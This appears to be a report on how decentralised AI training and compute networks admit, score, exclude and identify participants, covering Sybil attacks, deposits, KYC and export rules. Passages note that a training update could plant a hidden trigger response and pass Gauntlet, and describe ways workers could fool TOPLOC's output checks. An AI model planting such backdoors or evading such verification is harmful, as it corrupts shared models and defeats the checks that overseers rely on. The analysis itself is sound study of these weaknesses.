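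Someone who wants to organise a private training run on Akash joins as an ordinary tenant. Prime Intellect and Pluralis organised their own runs, so their entry rules for contributors don't show whether an outsider could start one.

The steps for registering on Bittensor and for renting or supplying a machine on Akash don't include showing an identity document. They do require tokens, which most people buy from an exchange, a company with its own entry rules. Covenant-72B's contributors also had to upload their work to online storage, which probably required an account with a storage company. An outside company can therefore prevent someone from taking part by refusing them, even if they meet the network's own conditions.

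### Network rules and company rules

Some entry conditions belong to the network's protocol, the shared rules that its computers enforce, while others belong only to a company's website or software. A condition belongs only to the company if someone who doesn't meet it can still join by writing their own software and sending correctly signed messages straight to the network.

Bittensor's registration fee is a protocol condition, because the blockchain won't assign a place without payment. The official mining software doesn't support Windows, but that is a limit of the software, not the protocol. Terms of service on a rental company's website usually restrict only the use of that website. If they forbid customers from a particular country, a customer there may break a contract by using the website, but can still deal with the blockchain directly.

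A company's conditions are harder to avoid when the company runs part of the system. Pluralis operated the program that admitted machines to its 2026 run, and only its own machines held the first and last stages of the model. An outsider could rewrite the software that contributors run, but Pluralis's machines wouldn't have to exchange data with the altered version.

The protocol's conditions for joining can change. A group that holds the Rao Foundation's keys controls upgrades to Bittensor's blockchain software, according to Bittensor, and can change registration settings. Entrants don't need anyone's approval today, but that group could require it. Participants who objected would have to fork the network.

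### Why one person can hold many keys

A large network can't reliably limit each person to one key unless a central authority vouches for identities. *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 Microsoft Research paper by Douceur, shows that without such an authority, one party can always pose as many (a Sybil attack), except under conditions that no large network can realistically meet.

In his model, participants know each other only through messages. A participant that can't ask a trusted authority whether two keys belong to different parties must either test the keys itself or rely on other participants to vouch for them.

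A test must be something that two parties could pass but one could not. For example, the tester might send every key a different puzzle and demand all the answers within a minute. But some parties have more computers than others. If the weakest party the network wants to admit has resources *r*, an attacker with resources *R* can pass as at least *R/r* parties, rounded down. A company with 80 B200s could pose as ten of Covenant-72B's eight-GPU contributors. The network could make the test harder, but that would shut out its smallest honest participants.

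The tests also have to happen at the same time. Otherwise an attacker can use one computer to solve the puzzles for any number of keys, one after another. Douceur notes that a storage test avoids this problem, because the tester can keep asking for pieces of the stored data. But the test takes up the participant's disk space for as long as it lasts, and that space is wasted unless the data is itself worth storing.

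Vouching has similar weaknesses. If a newcomer needs *q* existing participants to vouch for it, a group of attackers that already holds *q* accepted keys can vouch for any number of new ones. Even one attacker with a minimal computer can gain extra keys if honest participants run their tests at different times. The attacker presents one key to *q* of them, another to the next *q*, and so on. If there are 100 honest participants and each key needs ten of them to vouch for it, the attacker gets ten keys. A network that could survive 30% of its keys being dishonest could then survive only 3% of its participants being dishonest.

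Douceur's model assumes that every message to an honest participant arrives and that attackers can't flood the connections. Attackers have more opportunities on the real internet, so his result doesn't depend on assuming an unusually powerful attacker.

An operator with several keys does the most harm where a network relies on counting participants. Psyche randomly picks some contributors as witnesses to check which updates arrived and were valid. The coordinator accepts an update once enough witnesses confirm it. If one operator ran 12 of 20 contributors under separate keys, it would hold 60% of the witness places on average. Random selection helps only if the keys belong to different people. On a rental market, a provider with ten keys does less harm because each customer still receives the machine they paid for.

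### Paying with money, hardware or work

Because networks can't count people, they make each additional key cost something. Earlier volunteer projects had less need to. SETI@home, which used home computers to analyse radio signals from space, had more than 5 million participants at its peak, according to Gensyn. It paid them nothing, so false participants had little to gain, though some people cheated anyway. On a network that pays in tokens, a person may earn more by adding a second key.

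Bittensor's fee avoids the reuse problem in Douceur's puzzle test, because an attacker has to pay for every key and can't spend the same TAO twice. Bittensor's optional puzzles still have the problem, since a computer that has solved one puzzle can start on the next. The software makes the puzzles harder after each success to compensate, but the difficulty falls again over time, so a patient attacker can wait for easier puzzles.

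Training runs can also use the work itself as a continuing test of whether each key has its own hardware. Eight GPUs fully occupied with one contributor's share can't do another full share at the same time. The network still has to stop a contributor from submitting the same result under two keys, which is one use of the Covenant-72B validator's test for copied work. A party with enough hardware for two honest shares could still hold two keys, but the run would receive twice the work.

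None of these charges proves that two keys belong to two different people. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes certification by a trusted authority as the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks, but notes that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that each person gets only one certificate. In practice, this takes a manual or in-person check. The authority must also find and cancel lost or stolen certificates.

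Some networks rely on a central authority to tell machines apart without their designers realising it. Douceur discusses a storage system that identified machines partly by their internet addresses. This helped only because a central body controlled how addresses were handed out, and a proposed privacy feature for newer addresses would have weakened this protection. A key built into a chip similarly depends on trusting the manufacturer. Without some authority, a validator that refuses a key doesn't exclude the person behind it, who can make another in seconds. The only obstacle is the cost of getting the new key accepted.

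### When it pays to come back

A ban keeps someone away only if returning costs more than it is worth. For a person deciding whether to come back under a new key, returning pays if

expected gain > entry fee + (chance of losing the new deposit × deposit) + income lost by starting without a reputation

The risk of losing a deposit can deter the person when they first decide whether to cheat. Once they have forfeited it with the old key, staying away won't recover it, but the prospect of forfeiting another deposit can still deter them if they consider returning.

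The following figures are invented to illustrate the calculation. Suppliers pay an entry fee of 10 tokens and a deposit of 40 tokens. The renter also makes a deposit, but either spends it on computing or gets it back.

| | Supplier who cheats | Sanctioned supplier who works honestly | Banned renter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry fee | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Expected loss of deposit | 20 (50% chance) | 2 (5% chance) | 0 |
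| Income lost without a reputation | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| **Cost of returning** | **45** | **27** | **0** |
| Expected gain | 30 | 200 | 20 |
| **Does returning pay?** | **No** | **Yes** | **Yes** |

The same fee and deposit deter the cheat but not the sanctioned supplier, whose good work gives validators no reason to reject the new key. The supplier can keep earning for years, while the cheat expects to be caught again. The renter has almost nothing to lose, because a rental market doesn't need renters to have a good record if they pay in advance. Entry charges therefore protect a network from cheats much better than they enforce a government's ban.

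A similar example on Bittensor is a supplier that sells trading advice based on a strategy that looks excellent for months but carries a hidden risk of a very large loss. The supplier pays 10 TAO to register and earns 80 TAO before the strategy collapses, for a profit of 70 TAO. It can then register a new key and start again. Bittensor's software has no command for banning the supplier, so validators can only stop scoring the old key, which ends that key's income.

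Bittensor's answer is to turn part of the fee into a deposit that miners recover by working. This option now works on the main network, but every subnet starts with it off, according to Taostats' *Miner registration collateral*. If the total price is *T*, the owner chooses a share *p* to lock, up to 95%, and the miner loses the rest for good. For every token the miner earns, the software releases *k* tokens of the deposit. A cheat who earns *E* before validators stop scoring the key therefore makes

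profit = *E* + min(*pT*, *kE*) − *T*

Bittensor suggests locking 90% of the price and releasing 0.2 tokens for each token earned. If token prices stay constant, the cheat in its example does better under this scheme. After earning 80 TAO, it has recovered its 9 TAO deposit and lost only the other 1 TAO, so its profit rises from 70 TAO to 79. It breaks even after earning 8.3 TAO instead of 10.

A deposit deters this cheat only if the owner uses it to charge a higher total price. At a total price of 100 TAO, a miner using the same cheat would recover 16 TAO of the deposit and lose 4 TAO overall. An honest miner would permanently lose only 10 TAO, but would need 100 TAO upfront, or about $34,500 at the March 2026 price, and would get the whole deposit back only after earning 450 TAO.

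Deposits give miners a reason to keep their old keys. If a miner loses its place because of low earnings, its deposit stays with the key and counts towards the price of returning. A miner that starts again with a new key has to pay in full. Bittensor warns validators to store each key's history permanently, because otherwise a miner could lose its place, register the same key again and escape its bad record without paying in full for a new key.

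### Excluding people whom nobody has banned

Charging enough to deter cheats also keeps out honest people with little money. The table gives the cost of several roles, using the March 2026 token price and Galaxy Research's figure of at least $30,000 for a leading data-centre GPU.

| Role | What it takes | Approximate cost | Can the entrant recover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bittensor miner | Fee of 0.0005 to 100 TAO | $0.17 to $34,500 | No, apart from any part held as a deposit |
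| Bittensor validator | Stake worth about 1,000 TAO | $345,000 | Yes, by withdrawing it; supporters can also provide it |
| Creator of a Bittensor subnet | At least 1,000 TAO | $345,000 or more | Only through the subnet's earnings |
| Covenant-72B contributor | At least eight B200s | $240,000 or more | Partly, by selling or renting out the GPUs |

Participants sometimes need far more than the minimum to succeed. Bittensor says serious validators typically need stake worth at least 20,000 TAO, about $6.9 million at the same price. *Bittensor's Subnet Registration Costs Soar to $470,000*, an article on the investor website Value the Markets, put the cost of a new subnet above the protocol's minimum in June 2026. The site isn't a strong source, but the price is plausible because the cost doubles after each registration.

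A low fee doesn't guarantee a lasting place. Bittensor's 128 subnets have at most 32,768 places, 256 on each, and one miner may hold places on several. On a busy subnet, a newcomer competes with miners who have spent months improving their systems. It may have only half a day before another newcomer can replace it. A student with one gaming card might easily afford the fee but never earn it back.

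When each contributor has to hold a complete copy of the model, the minimum hardware rises with the model's size. Gensyn estimates that GPT-4 needed more than 10 terabytes of memory during training, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes. At that scale, each contributor would need at least 125 H100s, costing about $3.75 million at $30,000 each. Splitting the model among contributors, as Pluralis did, lowers the requirement. Lidin and colleagues list training with a wider and more varied group of participants as future work for Covenant.

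People without the hardware can rent it, but an ordinary cloud company requires an account. That company can refuse them, even though the training network has no operator that can. They could rent from an open market instead, if it has suitable machines and they can pay.

A network with such costs still counts as permissionless under Nabben and Zargham's definition, but for someone who can't afford eight B200s, the result may be the same as a refusal. The costs also keep out different people from those a government might want to exclude. A fee of $34,500 would stop most students, but probably not a sanctioned company with state backing.

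Networks can sometimes lower the initial cost. Bittensor's puzzle option lets people register without buying tokens first, though they still pay for the computer and electricity. Its deposit option doesn't lower the initial cost, because a miner has to pay the full price before earning any of it back. A subnet owner can lower the fee to admit poorer participants, but this also makes it cheaper for one person to register many keys.

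## How a network drops a participant

A network that registers strangers needs some way to refuse their work. In a shared training run, each accepted update changes every contributor's copy of the model, so one corrupted update can damage everyone else's work. A network can reduce this risk by approving a list of contributors in advance. Without a list, it has to judge the work after it arrives.

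A validator can ignore an update without removing its sender from the network, so the sender stays registered and can try again in the next round. Harsher responses are withholding pay, confiscating a deposit and blocking the machine's connection. Networks differ in which of these they can use and in who decides.

### How Gauntlet scores an update

Covenant-72B's validator used a scoring system called Gauntlet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues first ran it on a model with 1.2 billion parameters in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025). Contributors must upload their updates during a short period at the end of each round, and the validator ignores anything that arrives early or late.

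The main test gives each update a loss score:

loss score = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

Here θ is the model's current weights, Δ is the contributor's update, D is a small sample of text, and L is the model's error on that text. The number β sets how far the validator moves the weights when it tries the update. It is smaller than the step used in training because larger trial steps made the rankings inconsistent. A positive score means the update reduced the error.

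These scores vary a lot between rounds, even for a contributor that does the same thing every time, but contributors' ranking within a round is more stable. The validator therefore turns the scores into ratings like those used in chess. A contributor's rating rises when its update scores higher than the others tested in that round.

The test for copied work records +1 if an update helped more on the contributor's assigned text than on random text, and −1 if it didn't. The validator keeps a running average of these results:

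μ = γ × (old μ) + (1 − γ) × (+1 or −1)

The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much past results count. An honest contributor's average stays above zero, and one unlucky sample lowers it only slightly. Someone who copies another contributor's update submits work based on the wrong text, so their results are sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and their average stays near zero.

The validator also runs checks that take little compute on a larger group. It looks for missing, late or wrongly formatted updates, and compares a few numbers from each contributor's copy of the model with its own. A contributor fails if its copy is more than about three updates out of step. Each failure multiplies μ by 0.75, so eight in a row cut it to a tenth of its earlier value.

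The final score is μ times the rating. In the 2025 run, the merged update was drawn equally from the 15 highest scorers, with nothing from anyone else. Pay varied more gradually, because the software subtracted the lowest score from every score, squared the results and divided the reward in proportion to the squares. If four contributors scored 1, 2, 3 and 5, they would receive 0%, 5%, 19% and 76%. Squaring gives a person with ten GPUs a reason to register one strong key instead of ten weak ones, if the extra hardware raises the score enough.

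Contributors run their own software, so they can merge an update that the validator rejected. But their copy of the model would then diverge from the validator's, and they would start to fail the checks and lose income. So when the validator leaves a key off the list, the other contributors usually ignore that key too.

### What Gauntlet catches

During the Covenant-72B run, Lidin and colleagues counted an average of 24.4 contributors submitting updates at each step. The validator merged updates from an average of 16.9 and left out about 31%. The share rejected for bad work could be no higher than that and may have been lower, because the run merged at most 20 updates per step and deliberately kept spare contributors. The averages don't show how many of the excluded updates were copied, broken or merely worse than the rest.

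The direct evidence that the ratings work comes from a simulation by Lidin and colleagues with three contributors, none of whom was trying to deceive the validator. The one who trained on twice as much text rose above the ordinary contributor, and the one who had missed three rounds fell behind. The live 2025 run is somewhat reassuring. Its model scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, the same as a conventionally trained one, so bad updates can't have done much lasting damage, although the network's contributors may have used more text.

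Testing every update would take a lot of compute. In the 2025 run, validators could loss-test only five contributors each round. At least ten of the 15 updates on the merge list therefore entered the model without a fresh loss test by the validator that chose them. For those updates, the validator relied on the contributors' past ratings and the checks that need little compute.

A contributor can behave well until its rating is high and then send a harmful update. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that one bad update can get through before the score falls. To limit the damage, the 2025 software scaled all updates to the same size, so nobody could dominate a round by sending enormous numbers. Covenant-72B's software scaled them relative to the median size.

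They also acknowledge that the tests may miss some malicious behaviour. For example, an update could plant a hidden response to a rare phrase while still reducing errors on ordinary text, and Gauntlet would probably reward it.

### Checking answers in INTELLECT-2

INTELLECT-2's outside workers had a job that was easier to check. They ran a known model on set problems and sent back its answers. A validator could repeat all the work, but that would take as much computing as the original. Prime Intellect instead used a shortcut, which *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes. A model has to write an answer one token at a time, but it can read a finished answer in a single pass. According to Jaghouar and colleagues, this makes checking up to 100 times faster than writing.

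As the model generates text, the worker's software records the 128 largest numbers in the model's final internal layer once every 32 tokens and compresses them into a 258-byte proof. A validator that the company trusts then runs the finished text through the correct model and compares the numbers. They never match perfectly because different GPUs round differently, so the test allows up to 38 of the 128 to differ in their exponent, the part of a stored number that gives its rough size.

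Ong and colleagues report no errors in their trials. No honest match had more than 28 differences, while secretly changing the prompt produced at least 67 and swapping the model at least 125. Most of the researchers worked for Prime Intellect, and they set the limit after studying some of the same results, so an independent trial would be more convincing. Still, any limit between 28 and 67 would have separated the honest matches from the altered prompts and swapped models.

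The method may miss smaller changes, such as slight fine-tuning, and it can't reliably detect when a worker runs the model at 8-bit precision to save money. A worker could also let a small model write the answer and use the correct model only to produce the proof. INTELLECT-2's validators checked for this separately by looking for text with too many tokens to which the correct model assigns low probability. They also checked that workers hadn't cut answers short or picked easy problems.

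A test like this can also penalise honest providers. Ong and colleagues warn that a customer might search for prompts that make rounding errors accumulate, so that a provider who ran the right model fails the test.

Producing proofs slowed the workers by about 1%, and validators usually finished checking within a minute because they examined a random sample of each worker's answers. By contrast, Ong and colleagues calculate that zkLLM, which uses cryptographic proofs, would need about 23 days to prove one 2,000-token answer.

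When a validator rejected a file, the software confiscated stake from the node that sent it and evicted the node from the run. Prime Intellect's setup guide required a stake of 200 tokens, but the company had given participants those tokens when they signed up. Its *Contribution Guidelines* describe the computing itself as a donation for testing. A cheat could lose credit for past work and the right to continue, but no money of their own, so we can learn little from the run about how well a real deposit would deter cheating.

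INTELLECT-2 was also less open than its publicity suggested. Jaghouar and colleagues announced it as a run that anyone could contribute to without permission, and Hu and Rong accepted that description. The setup guide shows a new worker reporting several times that it isn't yet on the whitelist, then waiting for a validator to check it, then waiting for an invitation from the orchestrator, the Prime Intellect server that hands out tasks. A program may have approved everyone who asked, but the company could have turned a worker away at any of those points.

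### What good work doesn't reveal

If a Canadian university and a company on a sanctions list trained on the same text with the same settings, their updates would be almost identical. Gauntlet would give them almost the same score, because the loss test depends only on the update, the model and the text.

TOPLOC wouldn't help anyone find smuggled chips, because Ong and colleagues designed it to give the same verdict whatever GPU the worker uses. A method that could tell one GPU from another would need to preserve the small differences that TOPLOC ignores.

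The tests measure whether contributors did the job the coordinator set, so they don't reveal whether a training run is lawful either. If the coordinator is training a prohibited model, Gauntlet helps the coordinator by removing contributors whose work would have made the model worse.

A network's operator may learn more about a machine when it enrols than when it works. INTELLECT-2's worker software sent Prime Intellect each machine's internet address and hardware details. An internet address suggests which country a machine is in, though the owner can disguise this by routing traffic through a machine elsewhere. Prime Intellect could therefore have tried to use the addresses to exclude workers by location, but its tests of workers' answers wouldn't have helped it do so.

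### Who can remove whom

Even where anyone can join a network, the power to drop a participant usually rests with whoever controls a few identifiable keys or servers. In the 2025 version of Gauntlet, the validator with the largest stake published the list of updates to merge. Lidin and colleagues chose this arrangement for simplicity and say that later versions could share the task. Pay depended on scores from several validators, which Bittensor's software combines, so a contributor whose updates were left off the list could still have earned something.

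| Who | What they can do to a participant | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Bittensor validators | Give a key low scores, which cuts its pay and may cost it its place | Other validators' scores also count |
| The validator with the largest stake, in Gauntlet's 2025 version | Leave a key's updates out of the model | The key stays registered and may still earn |
| A Bittensor subnet's owner | Write scoring rules that a participant can't satisfy | The owner can't close registration entirely |
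| Prime Intellect, in INTELLECT-2 | Withhold an invitation, block an internet address or evict a node | The removal covers only the company's own runs |
| Holders of Bittensor's upgrade keys | Change the rules for everyone | Participants can leave or fork |
| Software maintainers | Publish a version that rejects certain keys | The people who run the nodes have to install it |

Gonka, an AI computing network, "jails" nodes that stop signing new blocks. Its participants can vote to change its governance rules, and their voting power depends on how much computing they have verifiably done. Those who do the most computing therefore have the most say over the rules, including any future rules on removal.

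In July 2024, after a theft from users' wallets, Bittensor's developers halted ordinary transactions on the chain. A small group could evidently stop everyone at once then, which is different from excluding one participant. By April 2026, three people managed the keys for upgrades. It is unclear whether anyone could still halt the chain as quickly as in 2024.

### The Covenant and Bittensor dispute

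On 9 April 2026, Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, announced that it was leaving Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of punishing the company and of secretly controlling a network that Steeves presented as having no single controller. The two men had co-written the 2025 Gauntlet paper.

The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported the accusations. Steeves answered most of them a day later, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). "Emissions" are the newly issued tokens that pay a subnet's participants. The last column of the table lists the evidence that could settle each point.

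| Dare's claim | Steeves's reply | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Steeves suspended emissions to Covenant's subnets | He has no power to do so; he sold some of the subnets' tokens, and any holder's sale changes emissions | Ledger records of sales, emissions and rule changes |
| He took away the team's power to moderate its channels | He temporarily stopped Dare from deleting criticism, then restored the ability | The chat service's logs |
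| He shut down the subnets' infrastructure on his own authority | He didn't know what the claim meant | Details from Dare |
| He timed large token sales to put pressure on Covenant | The sales were under 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams | The ledger for size and timing, though not for motive |
| He controls the three-person group that approves upgrades | No reply in his statement of 10 April | The ledger for signatures, though not for who influences the signers |

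Steeves agrees that he sold the tokens and that selling affects emissions, so even on his account a large holder can reduce a subnet's income without any administrative power. How much these sales reduced it is unclear. He also said that Covenant's three subnets weren't running and were using "burn code" to destroy nearly all the rewards they received instead of paying them out. If he is right, their miners were earning almost nothing before he sold.

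The claim about upgrades is more serious, because whoever controls them can change the rules for every participant. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, reported that a new website called Tao Papers had counted 41 upgrades between 2023 and 2026. The site claims that 38 of them came from infrastructure that Steeves controlled, and that the other two signers approved them within minutes and without public discussion. The ledger could be used to confirm the number and timing of the signatures, but not why the signers approved so quickly. They may have obeyed Steeves, or they may have already discussed the change in private.

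TAO fell 15% within two hours of the announcement. The drop shows how much investors valued Covenant, but it isn't evidence of who was telling the truth.

Steeves responded to the departure by promising "lock-based subnet ownership". A subnet's owner would lock up tokens as a sign of commitment, and investors could see well in advance if the owner planned to withdraw them. Investors could also shift their support to another team, which would then run the subnet. Token holders could thus replace an organiser, whereas most of the powers described above apply to people who work for one.

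Covenant lost its position on Bittensor but kept the model it had built there, Covenant-72B. It had already published the model's weights under a licence that allows reuse, and Dare said the company would continue its training work elsewhere.

### Ordering a network to expel someone

A validator that can reject a cheat's updates can reject anyone's, because the software merges whichever updates are on the validator's list and doesn't require a reason for leaving one out. A court or regulator that could identify the validator's operator and had legal authority over it could order it to leave out updates from a particular key. For INTELLECT-2, the order could simply have gone to Prime Intellect.

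An order to drop an honest supplier under sanctions would work less well than the removal of a cheat, partly because the other participants would gain nothing from it. A validator that complies loses useful work, and one in another country that keeps the supplier may get better results. On Bittensor, supporters who dislike a validator's decision can also move their stake to a rival, which over time could change which validators' decisions count.

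Participants who object strongly enough can fork the network or start a new run. For a project like Covenant-72B, the saved model is public, so the new group wouldn't have to train from scratch. It would still need roughly 17 well-equipped contributors at a time, and a way to pay them without the old network's newly issued tokens. A small group would find that difficult, but a large one might manage it, especially if the order had excluded many of the run's suppliers.

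Forks can also expel people. Helius, a company that serves developers on the Solana blockchain, describes a practice called "social slashing". If a validator attacks the network, the other participants agree to restart the chain under rules that confiscate the attacker's stake. They could do the same to someone named by a government. But this takes broad agreement and a lot of coordination, so it suits a rare emergency better than a sanctions list that changes every few weeks.

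Even a cooperative validator operator would need to know which keys belong to the people and companies on a sanctions list. The operator could obey an order to exclude one key within a single round, then unknowingly merge the same company's next update under a new key.

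## What an identity check adds to a key

An identity check links a key to a person, or to a fact about a person, before the key gains access. The network can then recognise someone who returns with a new key, which could make bans on cheats last much longer. The check would do less to exclude a sanctioned company, which can find someone else to register for it or move to a network that doesn't check.

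### Four conditions for keeping a person out

A register of approved keys excludes a particular person only if all of the following are true:

- The key belongs to one known person, and nobody else uses it.
- That person can't obtain unlimited other keys that the register accepts.
- Somebody who controls access refuses keys that aren't on the register.
- No equivalent network accepts the person.

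Bittensor's validators already ignore unregistered keys, but the register records a payment instead of a name, so a rejected miner can pay to register again. The miner can also offer the same GPUs on Akash. Douceur showed that software alone can't limit each person to one key.

A banned person needs only one way back in, so a ban costs them no more than the cheapest:

cost of evading a ban = the lowest of (using someone else's key, registering again, finding a participant who accepts unregistered keys, moving to another network)

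Stricter document checks may achieve nothing if a banned supplier has a cheaper way to evade the ban. Suppose, using invented figures, that nobody on the network accepts unregistered keys. The supplier could use another person's registered key for $5,000, buy false papers that pass the check for $50,000, or move to a rival network and lose $2,000 in earnings. If stricter checks raised the price of false papers to $500,000, the cheapest option would still be moving, at $2,000. If every rival network adopted the same checks, the cheapest option would be borrowing a key, at $5,000.

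The table applies the four conditions to the five classes of people whom a government or network might want to exclude.

| Class | Would a verified name identify them? | Could they get another accepted key? | Who would refuse them? | Would moving elsewhere defeat the ban? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctioned persons | Yes, if the check also covers a company's owners | Through a front company or an employee | Mainly participants with a legal duty | Yes |
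| Residents of embargoed countries | Only with proof of residence | Through a relative or company abroad | Mainly participants with a legal duty | Yes |
| Holders of illegally obtained chips | No | They may not need one | Nobody, unless the machine can be identified | Yes |
| Organisers of prohibited training runs | Partly; it links a customer's rentals but doesn't reveal their purpose | By dividing the run among several customers | Individual providers | Only if the other network has enough machines |
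| Participants who cheat | Yes, though a name isn't necessary | Not easily, if each person gets one key | Validators, who already want to | Not from the first network's point of view |

An identity check helps most against cheats. Validators only need a reliable way to tell whether they have banned the person before, and they don't mind if a cheat moves to a rival network.

An identity check would help against organisers of large prohibited runs mainly by letting providers add up everything one customer rents. This would make compute structuring harder, but only if the providers shared their records. Kryś and colleagues suggest that providers could also look for machines that regularly exchange data with one another, though organisers could disguise the pattern by exchanging updates less often.

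Embargoes are hard to enforce with passports because they usually depend on where someone lives, while a passport shows nationality. A check based on passports alone could reject an Iranian student in Toronto and accept a Canadian engineer living in Tehran. Identity checks help least with smuggled chips, because a smuggler with no criminal record can pass one and an honest buyer may own a stolen GPU without knowing it. Finding the chip requires a way to identify the hardware.

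### The checks proposed for cloud companies

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks come from banking. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed extending them to companies that sell large amounts of computing power. At the time, US export controls restricted sales of advanced chips to China but let Chinese companies rent the same chips over the internet. Egan and Heim preferred customer checks to a ban on renting. The United States can't recall an exported chip, whereas a cloud company can see how much computing a customer uses and cut the customer off at any time.

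The scheme would apply above a threshold of total computation, initially set near the amount used to train GPT-4. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they could estimate a customer's total without looking at its data. A customer approaching the threshold would provide its incorporation papers and the names of its directors. It would also provide the names, birth dates, nationalities and home addresses of everyone who controls the company or owns at least 25% of it. The cloud company would check these details against official registries and sanctions lists, and report customers who matched a government's description of high risk. Warning signs could include unclear funding or large data flows to a country of concern.

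Egan and Heim acknowledge that a customer's purpose is harder to verify than its identity. Some cloud services prevent even the provider from seeing what a customer is computing. Egan and Heim suggest checking how many chips a customer orders and how they are connected, since a large training run normally needs special links between chips. This clue is much weaker for decentralised training. Covenant-72B's contributors used separate eight-GPU machines connected over the internet, and each machine alone would have looked like an ordinary rental.

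Covenant-72B's contributors would also have fallen below the threshold, which is roughly GPT-4's training compute. That is about 2×10²⁵ FLOP on the usual estimates, or roughly 40 times what Covenant-72B used. A contributor who rented eight B200s for the whole run would have used about a seventeenth of Covenant's total, or one 700th of the threshold. Egan and Heim set the threshold high to spare small customers, but every contributor to a decentralised run may be one.

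The US Commerce Department proposed broader checks in January 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required American cloud companies to verify the identities of all their foreign customers, however much computing they used. The main concern was that foreign hackers were renting American servers, leaving them after an attack and quickly renting others, sometimes through foreign resellers who might not record the hackers' identities.

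Companies would have had to make their foreign resellers run the same checks. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* explains that a company would have had to form a reasonable belief about each foreign customer's true identity. If it couldn't, its procedures would have had to include a response, such as monitoring the account more closely or closing it. Commerce could also have restricted accounts for particular foreigners, or for people in a country that hackers often used.

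The proposal doesn't appear to have become law. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, listed it as not enacted in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025, and no final rule seems to have followed. According to a March 2026 presidential notice (Federal Register, 2026), a January 2025 order revoked the order behind the proposal's AI training reports. The notice still cites the 2021 order behind the identity checks, so Commerce could still finalize that requirement, but it would probably need new authority for the reports.

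Customer checks have since entered US law through export controls. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will give enough computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another listed country, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 H100s.

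Exporters are expected to keep records of the data centre's own customer checks. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the bureau presumes the exporter knew about a violation, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Checking the immediate customer may not be enough. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the rule also reaches customers who train or provide models for restricted companies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give suppliers the right to ask about their customers' customers.

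Whether the whole rule would survive a legal challenge is uncertain. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had previously advised that export rules didn't cover the service of providing computing power. The bureau had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, but Congress hasn't passed the bill.

A narrower January 2026 rule in the Federal Register applies a similar idea to certain chip sales to China and Macau. The recipient must use "rigorous" customer checks to prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.

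### Buyers, suppliers and organisers

These schemes are all designed to identify whoever receives computing power, which on a rental market such as Akash is the tenant. Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024) quotes the proposal's definition of a cloud product, which covers basic computing resources on which customers can run software of their choice. An Akash lease seems to fit this definition, so an American who rented out GPUs through Akash would probably have had to identify foreign tenants, just as Amazon would. Unlike Amazon, which has a compliance department, the American may have only four GPUs and know a tenant only by a key. A tenant who didn't want to be identified could choose a provider outside the United States.

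In a collective training run, contributors supply the computing power. Covenant-72B had at least 70 contributors, and the 2024 proposal wouldn't have required the run's organisers to identify them because they were suppliers rather than customers. A contributor who rented GPUs from an American cloud company might have had to show that company a passport, but the company had no reason to pass the name on to Covenant.

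The November 2026 rule has a similar gap. It restricts supplying computing power to a Chinese company, but a Chinese company that joined a run as a contributor would be the supplier. The rule might matter if a Chinese company organised the run. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) notes that the threshold adds up the power of digitally linked data centres, and machines training one model together arguably count as linked. Even so, a run the size of Covenant-72B could fall below the threshold. Seventeen contributors with eight B200s each have 136 chips, equivalent to about 310 H100s, since a B200 is rated at a little over twice an H100.

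Which role needs an identity check therefore depends on what the law is trying to achieve:

| Legal aim | Who has to be identified | What else the authority needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Stop money reaching a sanctioned person | Suppliers, validators and anyone else the network pays | Who owns the companies among them |
| Stop a restricted company using advanced chips | Renters and organisers | Whom they are working for |
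| Supervise large training runs | The organiser | The total computation across all suppliers |
| Find smuggled chips | The supplier | Which machine is doing the work |
| Trace misuse of a finished model | The person using the model | What the model did for them |

Checking everyone in every role would serve all these aims, but it would collect far more information than any one of them needs. A rule about supervising large runs gives no reason to identify 70 contributors if the organiser is known, whereas a ban on paying sanctioned persons does, even if each contributor does only a small part of the work.

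People who use finished models are the hardest group to check. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) contrasts customers who commit to long training jobs with users of finished models, who send huge numbers of small requests, often through software. A company could check a person's identity once, when they open an account, but someone else might send the later requests. Ansari adds that monitoring individual requests intrudes more on users' privacy than monitoring a training run.

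There may not always be an obvious person to check. Hu and Rong describe Spore.fun, a project whose AI agents hold their own tokens, pay for their own computing and create new agents without a human deciding each time. Egan and Heim suggest that KYC could stop a runaway AI system from renting computers, because only a legitimate legal entity could open an account. But a person could pass the check on the system's behalf, as a front company does for a sanctioned owner.

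### Three ways to check an identity

In the simplest design, a newcomer sends a passport or company papers to a single operator, who compares them with official records and sanctions lists before adding the newcomer's key to an approved list. INTELLECT-2 already had a list of approved workers, so Prime Intellect could have required documents before adding a key. The operator knows who owns each key and can remove anyone from the list, so the network is no longer permissionless.

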